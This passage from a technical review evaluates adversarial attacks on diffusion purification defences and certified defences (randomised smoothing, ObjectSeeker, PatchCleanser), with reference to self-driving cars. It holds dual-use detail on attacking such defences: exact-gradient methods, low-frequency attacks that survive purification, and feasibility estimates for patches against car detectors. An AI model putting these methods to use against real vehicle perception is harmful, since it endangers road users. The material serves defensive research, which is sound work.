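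An attacker can also compute exact gradients by using less memory and more time. The software runs the purifier once and stores only the image and the noise at each step. For 100 steps on CIFAR-10, the images take up little more than a megabyte. The software then works backwards, rerunning each step from its stored image and noise to compute the gradient, and discards the intermediate values before moving to the next. Kang and colleagues introduced this technique for diffusion purifiers. Du and colleagues tested their version on another iterative purifier, where ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory after 150 steps. Recomputation kept memory use constant and roughly doubled the time.

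Attacks computed through the purifier are hard to implement correctly. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) found faults in all the earlier implementations it examined. In some cases, a rounding difference could make the software run the network at slightly different noise levels in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Guided purifiers, such as GDMP, caused a bigger problem. The attacked image influences their output both as the starting point and as the reference for guidance, and earlier software ignored the second influence.

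None of these methods deals with the randomness. For that, attackers use EOT and average the gradient over $N$ runs with different noise:

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(P(x,z_n)),y\big).$$

$P(x,z_n)$ is the purified image in run $n$. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of $N$, so 20 runs reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. Kassis and colleagues point out that standard attack software did these runs one at a time, which led researchers to use too few. Their own attack did them in parallel and used up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

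### DiffPure's score from 2022 to 2026

The table lists the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. WRN stands for WideResNet, and WRN-70-16 is the larger classifier.

| Attack | Gradient | Classifier | Scoring rule | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | WRN-28-10 | One run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | WRN-28-10 | One run | 46.84% |
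| DiffAttack, 2023 | Recomputed, with an extra loss | WRN-28-10 | As published | 46.88% |
| DiffHammer, 2024 | Approximate | WRN-70-16 | Worst of 10 | 22.66% |
| DiffBreak, 2025 | Exact | WRN-70-16 | Worst of 10 | 17.19% |
| DiffBreak, 2025 | Exact | WRN-70-16 | Majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| MEFA, 2026 | Exact | WRN-28-10 | One run | 45.69% |
| MEFA, 2026 | Exact | WRN-28-10 | Average of 50 | 42.75% |

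By far the clearest improvement in the attacks came in 2023, when Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method. Exact gradients brought little further improvement. MEFA, an attack by Du and colleagues from three years later, gives almost the same single-run accuracy as Lee and Kim's.

DiffAttack adds a second loss to PGD. It pushes the images in the denoising run away from the images at the same noise levels in the noising run:

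$$L_{\text{dev}}=\mathbb E_t\big[w(t)\,d(x_t,x_t')\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the image during noising, $x_t'$ the image during denoising, $d$ a measure of distance and $w$ a weight. Because this loss applies at many intermediate steps, part of the gradient has a shorter path back to the image and is less likely to vanish. Kang and colleagues also argue that a larger $L_{\text{dev}}$ makes the diffusion model's estimates less accurate.

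DiffAttack was weaker in a retest than its published result suggested. When Du and colleagues saved its attacked images and purified them again with new noise, robust accuracy was 55.5% in a single run and 61.6% when they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 runs. They warn that an evaluation can overestimate an attack if it counts the attack as successful the first time a random run fails. Some of those failures happen by chance and disappear when the purifier draws new noise.

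*DiffHammer* (2024) starts from the idea that only some of the purifier's random runs are vulnerable to an attack, and that gradients from the resistant runs mislead the attacker. Its more lasting contribution was to count an attack as successful if it defeats the purifier in any of several runs. Kassis and colleagues adopted this worst-of-N rule, corrected the gradients, and added a majority vote for comparison.

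### How the scoring rule changes the result

Suppose an attacked image has a 10% chance of being misclassified each time it is purified. The probability of at least one failure in ten independent runs is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\% .$$

A majority vote fails only if at least six of the ten runs do, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{10-k}\approx 0.015\% .$$

The same attack on the same image therefore looks very effective under one rule and almost useless under the other. The next table shows the same calculation for other failure rates.

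| Chance of failure per run | At least one failure in 10 | Majority of 10 fails |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.015% |
| 30% | 97% | 5% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% |
| 70% | practically 100% | 85% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 99.8% |

The results of Kassis and colleagues show this effect clearly. Under BPDA, which gives poor gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 72.3% by majority vote but only 32.8% by worst-of-10. The worst-of-10 figure is even lower than DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy under exact gradients, which was 39.5%.

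The worst-of-10 rule can also give the attacker far more than ten chances per image. Kassis and colleagues ran up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first success. If they checked ten runs at each step, as DiffHammer does, the attacker had up to 1,000 chances. An image with a failure rate of 0.1% per run would then count as a failure 63% of the time.

Purified images can be misclassified even when nobody has attacked them. In Du and colleagues' tests, accuracy on clean images with DiffPure was 89.0% in a single run and 93.3% when they averaged 50 runs, which means that a fair number of images fail occasionally. A rough calculation from these figures puts worst-of-10 accuracy on clean images at no more than about 85%, and possibly much lower. Kassis and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 89.1% alongside their worst-of-10 result, but the 89.1% looks more like a single-run figure. Some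 of the apparent damage may therefore not come from the attack.

A car purifies each frame anew, so the more suitable scoring rule depends on the attacker's goal. A hiding attack with a 10% chance of success per frame has a one-in-a-million chance of making a tracker like Apollo's delete a pedestrian in a given stretch of six frames. But if the car remembers any speed limit it reads in a single frame, a creating attack with the same success rate has a 96% chance of making it remember a false one within 30 frames. Majority scoring is closer to the first case and worst-of-N to the second.

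Assuming independence between frames is more reasonable here than it was for patches on undefended detectors, because the purifier draws new noise for each frame. But the failure rate still depends on distance and angle, and if it rises to 90% for a second, new noise doesn't help much.

### Whether voting protects a car

Kassis and colleagues recommend a majority vote as a stronger way to use a purifier. The vote clearly looks better than their worst-of-10 result, but a developer would want to compare it with purifying once. Du and colleagues' results allow that comparison, although they averaged the classifier's outputs instead of counting votes.

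| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | One run | Average of 50 runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| BPDA | 80.4% | 86.1% |
| DiffAttack, purified again | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| MEFA, exact gradients | 45.7% | 42.8% |

Averaging helped against the weaker attacks but slightly lowered accuracy under the strongest one, because a strong attack makes many images fail in more than half of runs. A vote nearly always corrects an image that fails in 30% of runs, but it makes the wrong answer more likely for one that fails in 70%. With 510 test images, the drop of 3 points could be partly chance, though accuracy also fell, from 40.2% to 35.3%, in the same test of a different diffusion purifier.

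The vote makes evaluations more reliable. Du and colleagues repeated an attack three times on the same 60 images. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% in a single run, and from 55% to 58% when averaged over 50 runs.

Purifying each frame ten times would multiply a running time that is already too long for a car. The software could instead combine the results of ten successive frames, much as a tracker already does. This would provide new noise without extra computation, but it would delay the car's response, because ten frames take a third of a second at 30 frames a second.

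### Steering the denoiser

Supporters of purification argue that a diffusion model can only return natural-looking images, and that adversarial examples aren't natural. For an ideal diffusion model, Kassis and colleagues cite a formula for the probability of a purified image $\hat x$ given the input $x$:

$$\Pr(\hat x\mid x)\;\propto\;p(\hat x)\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{a\,\|\hat x-x\|^2}{2(1-a)}\right).$$

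Here $p(\hat x)$ is the probability of $\hat x$ among natural images, and $a$ comes from the noising formula at $t^*$. The output should therefore be natural and close to the input. An image that still contains an unnatural attack has a tiny $p(\hat x)$, so an ideal purifier would almost never return it.

A real purifier only estimates the score, using a neural network that attackers can fool like any other. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack with exact gradients can alter each denoising step slightly until the purifier itself produces an image that the classifier gets wrong, so the attacker's original pattern doesn't have to survive purification.

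They support this with a theorem that describes the attack as changing the weights of the denoising network. This wording is misleading because the weights never change. The attacker changes the input, so the network follows a different path. The theorem mainly restates that an EOT attack increases the average chance of a wrong answer over all the purifier's random runs. A developer can't use it to determine how far an attacker can steer a particular network within a given budget.

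The experiments are better evidence. If plain gradients already steer the purifier, DiffAttack's extra loss and DiffHammer's selection of runs shouldn't be necessary. With corrected gradients, both did about as well as the plain attack on DiffPure by majority vote. On GDMP, DiffHammer did clearly worse, leaving 25.4% accuracy, compared with 16.8% for the plain attack. DiffAttack did slightly better than the plain attack on GDMP, at 14.5%, but worse on ImageNet.

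Kassis and colleagues tested 256 ImageNet photographs at 4/255. They purified each image eight times for scoring.

| Classifier and purifier | Clean, majority | Attacked, worst of 8 | Attacked, majority of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure | 77.0% | 12.1% | 29.7% |
| DeiT-S, DiffPure | 77.3% | 21.1% | 32.8% |
| DeiT-S, GDMP | 75.0% | 20.7% | 32.8% |

Nie and colleagues reported 44.4% accuracy for DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 and 43.2% with DeiT-S. In a smaller test with 100 photographs, Du and colleagues found 34% for WideResNet-50-2 when they averaged 50 runs. This is close to the majority result of Kassis and colleagues, and both are well below the original 44.4%. Purification still has some effect, since an ordinary classifier gets almost no images right under such an attack.

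MimicDiffusion is an extreme case of a defence that looked strong because it was tested with incorrect gradients. It generates the purified image from pure noise and uses the camera image only as guidance. That guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to compute the gradient of a gradient. Standard software doesn't do this unless the user enables it, and without it the attack gets no useful information about how the camera image affects the output.

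The original study reported robust accuracies of 92.7% and 92.3% with the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradients, the accuracies fell to 2.7% and 4.3% under the worst-of-N rule. However, they used 128 runs, so even a 1% failure rate per run would produce at least one failure 72% of the time. The majority results of 25.8% and 27.7% are more informative, and still lower than DiffPure's.

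### Broad changes that survive the noise

PGD often produces a fine pattern in which neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions. DiffPure's noise hides such patterns fairly well, so Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes low-frequency changes, which extend smoothly over many pixels.

The attack adds a change $\delta$ to the image and then passes the result through a series of adjustable filters $B$. Each filter replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, but here each pixel has its own. The attack adjusts $\delta$ and all the weights to minimise

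$$\ell\big(f(P(B(x+\delta))),y\big)+c\,\max\big\{\text{LPIPS}(x,B(x+\delta))-\tau,\;0\big\}.$$

The first term is the probability that the classifier gives the correct answer after purification. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their features inside a neural network. The second term penalises the attack only when this difference exceeds $\tau=0.05$, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Further constraints on colour help preserve edges.

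This attack defeated DiffPure and GDMP even under majority voting. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was between 0% and 0.4% for three classifiers. On CIFAR-10, where the defence took a vote over 128 runs, robust accuracy was between 0% and 3.1%.

These results can't be compared directly with the 39.5% for the ordinary attack because the attacks had different limits. An LPIPS limit allows much larger changes to individual pixels where they are hard to notice. Kassis and colleagues chose a limit of 0.05 based on earlier work on imperceptible changes. Measuring how much the filters contribute would require running the ordinary pixel attack under the same LPIPS limit.

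Smooth changes will probably survive purification, though, because they still stand out after DiffPure adds noise, as a colour tint or MIRAGE's shadows do. The diffusion model will tend to keep them if they look like ordinary shading.

### Training, more noise and secrecy

One response could be to train the purifier on attacked images, as the OSCP and DBLP teams did, though their published tests provide little evidence about this kind of attack. Kassis and colleagues put an adversarially trained classifier behind an ordinary DiffPure purifier, and its robust accuracy under the low-frequency attack was 0.8%. That test shows the limits of training the classifier on small pixel changes, but the purifier had no such training.

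Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, instead use far more noise. On CIFAR-10, their noise has a standard deviation of 16, compared with 0.34 for DiffPure at $t^*=0.1$ when the image keeps its full strength. Hardly anything of the original is left, so NADD repeatedly pulls the image towards a target while denoising it:

$$\bar x=x+u,\qquad \kappa_{\min}\le\|u\|\le\kappa_{\max}.$$

The displacement $u$ has a random direction and a random length between the two limits. Nguyen and colleagues call this the ring proximity condition. It is meant to keep the result close enough to $x$ to preserve the scene but far enough away to avoid restoring the attack.

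The ring probably doesn't remove the attack. The best values of $\kappa_{\max}$ in the tests were between 0.4 and 1. An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of about 1.7, or twice that if pixel values run from −1 to 1. A shorter step in a random direction cancels almost none of it, so the target still contains the attack.

Stopping NADD's correction before denoising is complete matters much more. When Nguyen and colleagues let the correction continue to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero. In their standard setting, it stops when the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.585, about the noise level that DiffPure has at $t^*=0.17$, and the diffusion model finishes the denoising alone. Lee and Kim had already found that DiffPure became more robust on CIFAR-10 when they raised the noise to about that level, so this final stage may explain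 a good part of NADD's advantage.

NADD's robust accuracy was 59.5% under PGD with EOT over 20 runs. In the same comparison, DiffPure scored 46.8%, Lee and Kim's slower purifier 55.8%, and adversarially trained classifiers 65% to 66%. These classifiers give the same output every time for a given image, so their results don't depend on how repeated random runs are scored.

For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% accuracy at 4/255, which they call a record. They used AutoAttack, which was much weaker than PGD against NADD on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 71.1%. ImageNet accuracy may therefore be lower under PGD. The main results also come from single runs, and Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed for NADD to future work. NADD takes 1.08 seconds per photograph on an H100 graphics card. This is much faster than Lee and Kim's purifier, but a car at 100 km/h would travel 30 metres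 in that time.

Kassis and colleagues suggest keeping part of the purification process secret. Secret random numbers alone wouldn't be enough, since EOT is designed for attackers who can't predict the noise. The defender would have to hide how the purifier uses the noise, or switch between procedures that the attacker doesn't know.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that this may not help much. They computed attacks on a stand-in purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested them unchanged on other purifiers. They used the same classifier and a budget of 4/255 throughout. The table shows how often the classifier was wrong.

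| Purifier in front of the classifier | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the stand-in |
|---|---:|---:|
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| Divide and Conquer | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| Sample-specific noise | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |

Attacking the classifier alone had almost no effect against DiffPure, which caused errors on 4.8% of clean images even without an attack. Computing the attack through a stand-in for DiffPure that needs less computation made it succeed in most cases and took 2.3 minutes per image. The stand-in had to be a diffusion purifier, because attacks computed through an averaging filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time.

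Choosing the amount of noise separately for each image seems to have weakened the defence. The method in the table adds less noise to images that its diffusion model rates as normal. Attacked images optimised through a similar model may be rated normal enough to receive too little noise. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### An attacker at the roadside

An attacker with a printed patch is in a much weaker position than the attackers in these experiments. Wang and colleagues' attacker didn't know the target purifier, but knew every weight of the classifier behind it and could set each pixel exactly. Patches computed on public networks rarely fooled production cars, even without a purifier. Until someone obtains the car's own perception network, not knowing that network is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than not knowing the purifier.

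All these attacks through purifiers targeted classifiers. The gradient methods can also be applied to a detector, because the chain rule works for any loss. For a hiding attack, the attacker would keep the usual objective and average it over the purifier's noise and the possible views. Each random draw can combine a new view with new noise, so the attacker doesn't need to run every view with every noise sample.

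A rough estimate suggests that computing a patch through the purifier is feasible. Purifying an ImageNet photograph with DiffPure takes about 11 seconds, and computing an exact gradient by recomputation takes perhaps four times as long. With 20 draws per step and 1,000 steps, one graphics card would need about ten days. Full camera frames would take longer, but the attacker has to compute the patch only once. MIRAGE already computes gradients through a diffusion model and a mapping network together, though it uses the diffusion model to create the attack, not as a defence.

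The accuracies don't carry over as easily, since purification alone can make a detector miss small objects. Steering the denoiser might also be more damaging in a street scene. An attack on a classifier only has to change the purified image's label, but an attack on a detector could make the diffusion model replace a pedestrian with road or turn a shadow into a car. But a printed patch covers only a small part of the frame, so it gives the attacker less control over the denoising than changing every pixel would.

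Patch defences that repaint a region are also difficult to attack this way, because their yes-or-no decisions about which pixels to replace have no useful gradient. An attacker could replace each decision with a smooth transition while computing the patch, then test the patch on the real defence. The adaptive tests of DIFFender and DisPatch didn't do this, so they are weaker evidence than the attacks on DiffPure.

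The choice of diffusion model also matters. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a purifier trained on pictures of food. The classifier still got 82.8% of clean images right when they averaged 50 runs, but only 7.7% under attack. With a purifier trained on CINIC-10, which includes CIFAR-10 and similar photographs, it got 37.9% right under attack. A ready-made diffusion model can therefore seem to work well enough on clean street scenes and still provide very little protection.

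## What can be guaranteed

New attacks on DiffPure have repeatedly lowered its measured accuracy, and future attacks could lower it further. A certificate avoids this uncertainty because it is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's output. Randomised smoothing, one way to obtain certificates, works particularly well with diffusion models but covers only faint changes. Certificates against patches use masks instead and don't need a diffusion model.

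### A vote over thousands of noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on very noisy images, so Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a ready-made diffusion model in front of the classifier. The diffusion model removes the noise from each copy using the one-step estimate $\hat x_0$.

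Suppose that, under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier gives the winning label with probability $p$. No change to the image with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then make another label win. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve to its left. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times2.33=1.16$.

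An attack moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, all the copies that the classifier gets wrong lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the cloud, beyond a flat boundary. That boundary is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the original image, so the attacker has to move the cloud that far before half the copies are wrong. The proof makes no assumptions about the networks and doesn't depend on gradients. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether certificates make models secure, gives a more general formula that also uses the runner-up's probability $p_B$:

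$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

It reduces to the simpler one when the runner-up gets all the remaining votes.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates a lower limit for it from a large sample of votes. If ten copies all get the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is only 0.501, which gives a radius of almost zero. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the limit rises to 0.9993 and the radius to $3.2\sigma$. Another 90,000 unanimous votes would only increase the radius to $3.8\sigma$.

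### How small the certified changes are

The table compares the radius of 1.16 with some changes to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Change | Euclidean length |
|---|---:|
| Certified radius for $\sigma=0.5$, $p=0.99$ | 1.16 |
| Every value by 1/255 | 1.5 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every value by 4/255 | 6.1 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 12.2 |
| Full-range patch of 50 by 50 pixels | 86.6 |

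The certificate does not cover a patch, the usual budget of 8/255, or even a change of one brightness step across the whole image. The defence may still resist larger attacks in practice, but there is no proof that it does.

More votes can't close this gap, because certifying a length of 12.2 with $\sigma=1$ would take over $10^{34}$ unanimous votes. Certifying the same length with 10,000 votes would require a $\sigma$ of about 3.8. The image's weight in the diffusion model's noising formula would then be only 0.13, less than half its weight at step 500, and little of a street scene would remain.

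### Results with diffusion denoisers

Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system labels correctly with a proven radius at least as large as the one stated.

| Noise $\sigma$ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
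| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The classifier alone reached 88.6%. The zeros occur because 10,000 votes can't certify a radius above $3.2\sigma$, which is 0.8 at $\sigma=0.25$. That noise level is about the same as DiffPure's ImageNet setting of $t^*=0.15$.

At a radius of 0.5, the best earlier method had reached 57%. Carlini and colleagues say that up to a radius of 2 their method beats models trained specifically for smoothing, but in their own comparison one such model is slightly ahead at 1.5 (39.8%) and 2.0 (30.4%), and well ahead at 3.0 (23.4%). The diffusion model's advantage is therefore largest for the faintest attacks. With heavy noise, it tends to add details that belong to a different class.

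This is also why a single denoising step works better than the usual long series of random steps, which produces sharper images that are less faithful to the original. A deterministic sampler did better still, raising a standard classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma=1$ from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model for each copy.

Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 with batches of 32. Certifying one photograph takes about 8 minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or over 4 hours if it is the time for each copy. For CIFAR-10, they used 100,000 copies of each image, which takes two minutes at the speed they report for that dataset.

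If a car needed only a label, it could use far fewer copies and abstain when the vote was close. It would then have to rely on certified accuracy measured in advance on test images, without knowing whether the certificate covered the current frame. Even a certificate for that frame would prove only that the label is stable, and the label could still be wrong.

Several later methods try to improve the prediction for each noisy copy. *DensePure* (2022) denoises each copy repeatedly and takes a majority vote. Its certified accuracy levels off at around 40 repetitions, which would mean 400,000 denoising runs for 10,000 copies. *DiffSmooth* (2023) instead adds a little new noise to each purified image and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. It reports higher certified accuracy than the method of Carlini and colleagues at every radius, even with a similar amount of computation.

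The classifier can also be improved, because denoised images differ slightly from the photographs it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8% by further training a CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the mismatch to errors in the diffusion model's noise estimate and trains the classifier to withstand them. It claims the best results to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

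*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level from image to image. This is difficult because an attacker might then influence the noise level as well as the vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) adapts the denoising to the image, but its introduction still describes smoothing in general as protecting only against small attacks and reducing accuracy on clean images.

Other methods are designed to reduce the computation. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains one model to relate noisy images directly to clean ones, and reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation of diffusion-based methods. *RRISE* (2026) replaces the thousands of noisy copies with a single pass through a network that estimates the radius. That would be fast enough to consider for a car, but the estimated radius can be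 too large, so it is not a guarantee without a proven limit on the error.

### Pixels, distances and boxes

Smoothing extends easily to segmentation, which labels every pixel. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this to certify explanations of a classifier's decisions pixel by pixel. Each pixel gets its own vote and radius, and the software can abstain on uncertain pixels, which probably include the edges of objects. A camera frame has two million pixels, so the software also has to allow for the chance that some of its estimates are wrong. A simple correction lowers the largest possible radius from $3.2\sigma$ to about $2.9\sigma$.

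The loss of detail is a bigger problem. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested one-step denoising on several tasks without computing certificates. Its high noise setting, step 396, corresponds to about $\sigma=1$ with the usual schedule. Denoising clean images at this setting lowered a small model's segmentation score from 79.3 to 61.3 and increased its depth error by 44%. In one picture, the denoiser removed a boat, and the segmentation map was empty. The test images were ordinary photographs and indoor scenes, not driving images.

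At step 10, the noise barely harmed clean images but gave little protection. Under the most effective attack, with a budget of 3/255, classification accuracy was 2.2%. Even 10,000 unanimous votes at this noise level would certify a radius of only about 0.07, while the attack's perturbation can have a length of up to 4.6.

A distance or the edge of a box is a number, so there are no labels to vote on. Averaging the results would be risky because a few extreme values can shift the average a long way. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. For any attack of length up to $\varepsilon$, the median stays between two percentiles of the results for the unattacked image:

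$$\underline p=\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma),\qquad \overline p=\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0.36$, the bounds on the median are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If 85% of the noisy copies put the left edge of a car between pixels 400 and 412, and the rest are split equally on either side, no attack within the budget can move the median edge outside that range. The same method could certify the distance to the car ahead, which would be simpler than certifying boxes because distance is a single number.

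Detectors return lists of varying length in no fixed order. An extra box in one noisy copy may move a pedestrian from third place to fourth, and the software would then compare the pedestrian with a different object. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position or confidence and group them by class or by area of the image. They fill empty places with infinity. If a box is missing from too many copies, its upper limit becomes infinite and the certificate fails.

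They treat the class as a fifth number alongside the four box coordinates, and it must be the same at both percentiles. They then combine the coordinate limits into the worst possible box and check whether it still overlaps the true box enough. Because each coordinate has its own median, the final box can combine edges from different predictions. The limits may also be wider than necessary, since they allow all four edges to take their worst values at once.

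The method needs no retraining and works with standard detectors such as YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Chiang and colleagues describe it as the first certified defence for object detection against attacks of limited Euclidean length. However, their example certificates use a length limit of 0.36. Spread evenly over an image of 416 by 416 pixels, an attack of that length changes each colour value by about an eighth of a brightness step.

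### Proofs against a single patch

The proof in *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that a patch can't change pixels outside it. The method divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it masks one side of the image and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side, giving 120 masked images. Any line that doesn't cross the patch produces one image without it, whatever the patch's shape. If the detector finds a pedestrian in that image, the attacker can't prevent that detection.

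The same car will appear in many of the masked images, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicates without letting the attacker exploit this step. It discards a box $b_m$ from a masked image only if a box from the original image covers more than 60% of it, and merges similar boxes among those that remain. To certify an object with true box $b$, the evaluator checks every possible patch position. For each, there must be a patch-free masked image with a box that satisfies

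$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b|}{|b|}>T ,$$

where $|\cdot|$ is an area and $b_m\setminus b$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the true box. Even if the attacker creates a false box to replace $b_m$, that box must then cover more than a share $T$ of the object.

The main tests use $T=0$, so the guarantee is only that some box of the right class will overlap the object at least slightly. A box around the entire image would satisfy this. Xiang and colleagues also describe a version that guarantees an intersection over union of 0.5, but only if the patch is far from the object.

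The table shows results for a square patch covering 1% of the image. Certified recall is the share of all objects that have the guarantee, measured at settings where the detector finds 80% of objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images.

| Images and detector | AP, no defence | AP, ObjectSeeker | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch nearby | Certified, patch on object |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
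| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, Swin | 93.9% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6% | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

The defence barely affects clean images, and it offers useful protection against a patch on a billboard. For a patch on the object itself, at most 22.5% of objects have the guarantee. One reason is that a patch covering 1% of the image can completely hide a small object, and 47% of the objects in COCO are smaller than that. Assuming a fixed patch size is too pessimistic for a patch on a pedestrian's coat, which appears smaller as the pedestrian gets farther away.

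A guarantee that holds in only some frames could still be useful for a car. If a tracker deletes an object after 60 consecutive misses, one guaranteed detection every 60 frames would prevent a hiding attack from erasing it. However, the basic guarantee doesn't ensure that the detected box fits well enough for the tracker to match it to the object. Xiang and colleagues report a latency of 40 milliseconds on VOC images, using eight graphics cards and other optimisations. That is much faster than most diffusion purifiers, but eight graphics cards is a lot of hardware for one camera.

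The proof assumes only one patch. With patches on several people, there may be no line that leaves one person visible and hides all the patches. Xiang and colleagues tried combining pairs of masks against two smaller patches, and certified recall for patches on the object was 5.1%. They checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so even this figure isn't fully proven.

In the many-patch test by Ma and colleagues, ObjectSeeker lowered the average mAP@0.5 of two detectors from 0.704 to 0.497. Its single-patch assumption explains why it didn't help, but not why it made detection worse. ObjectSeeker keeps every box that the detector finds in the original image, so at the same confidence threshold it shouldn't find fewer people than the detector alone. Yet average recall for Faster R-CNN under AdvPatch fell from 0.546 to 0.152. Different thresholds or a problem with the implementation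 probably contributed.

### Certificates for traffic signs

Traffic signs are a hard case for masking because a mask can hide the one digit that matters. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on German signs with PatchCleanser, a masking defence for classifiers. It used 36 overlapping square masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers a patch of 2.4% of the image, wherever the patch is. On a sign 60 centimetres wide that fills the image, such a patch would measure about 9 by 9 centimetres.

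PatchCleanser first classifies the image with each mask in turn. If the labels disagree, it goes back to each mask that gave a minority label and adds every possible second mask. It accepts the minority label only if the label never changes, and otherwise returns the majority label. To certify an image, the classifier must label the clean version correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks. The mask that covers the patch then gives the correct label whatever the second mask is. A wrong label can't pass the second round of masking, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label.

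With an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, only 4.8% of the 2,000 test images had a certificate. With a smaller network, none of the 651 speed-limit signs had a certificate, and a single mask near the centre raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on images with pairs of these masks, often placed near the centre. For ResNet-50, the share of images with a certificate rose to 60.0%, while accuracy with the defence on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

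This is a large improvement for a small change in training, but no training can restore a digit that the masks hide completely. The guarantee also doesn't cover several stickers on one sign, as in the 2017 stop-sign attack, or attacks that stop a detector from finding the sign.

In an actual patch attack, the defended ResNet-50 labelled 85.7% of the images correctly, compared with 80.7% without the defence. That attack did not account for the defence and placed the patch at only one random position in each image, so the certified 60.0% is the safer figure to rely on against a capable attacker with a single patch. All the patches were digital, and the team trained each network only once.

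Xiang and colleagues also evaluated ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, on KITTI's recorded drives. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies smoothing to forecasts of where road users will go, a step that comes after camera perception. Neither study certifies a diffusion denoiser in front of a car's detector, and a proof for a single image or forecast doesn't guarantee that the car will brake in time.
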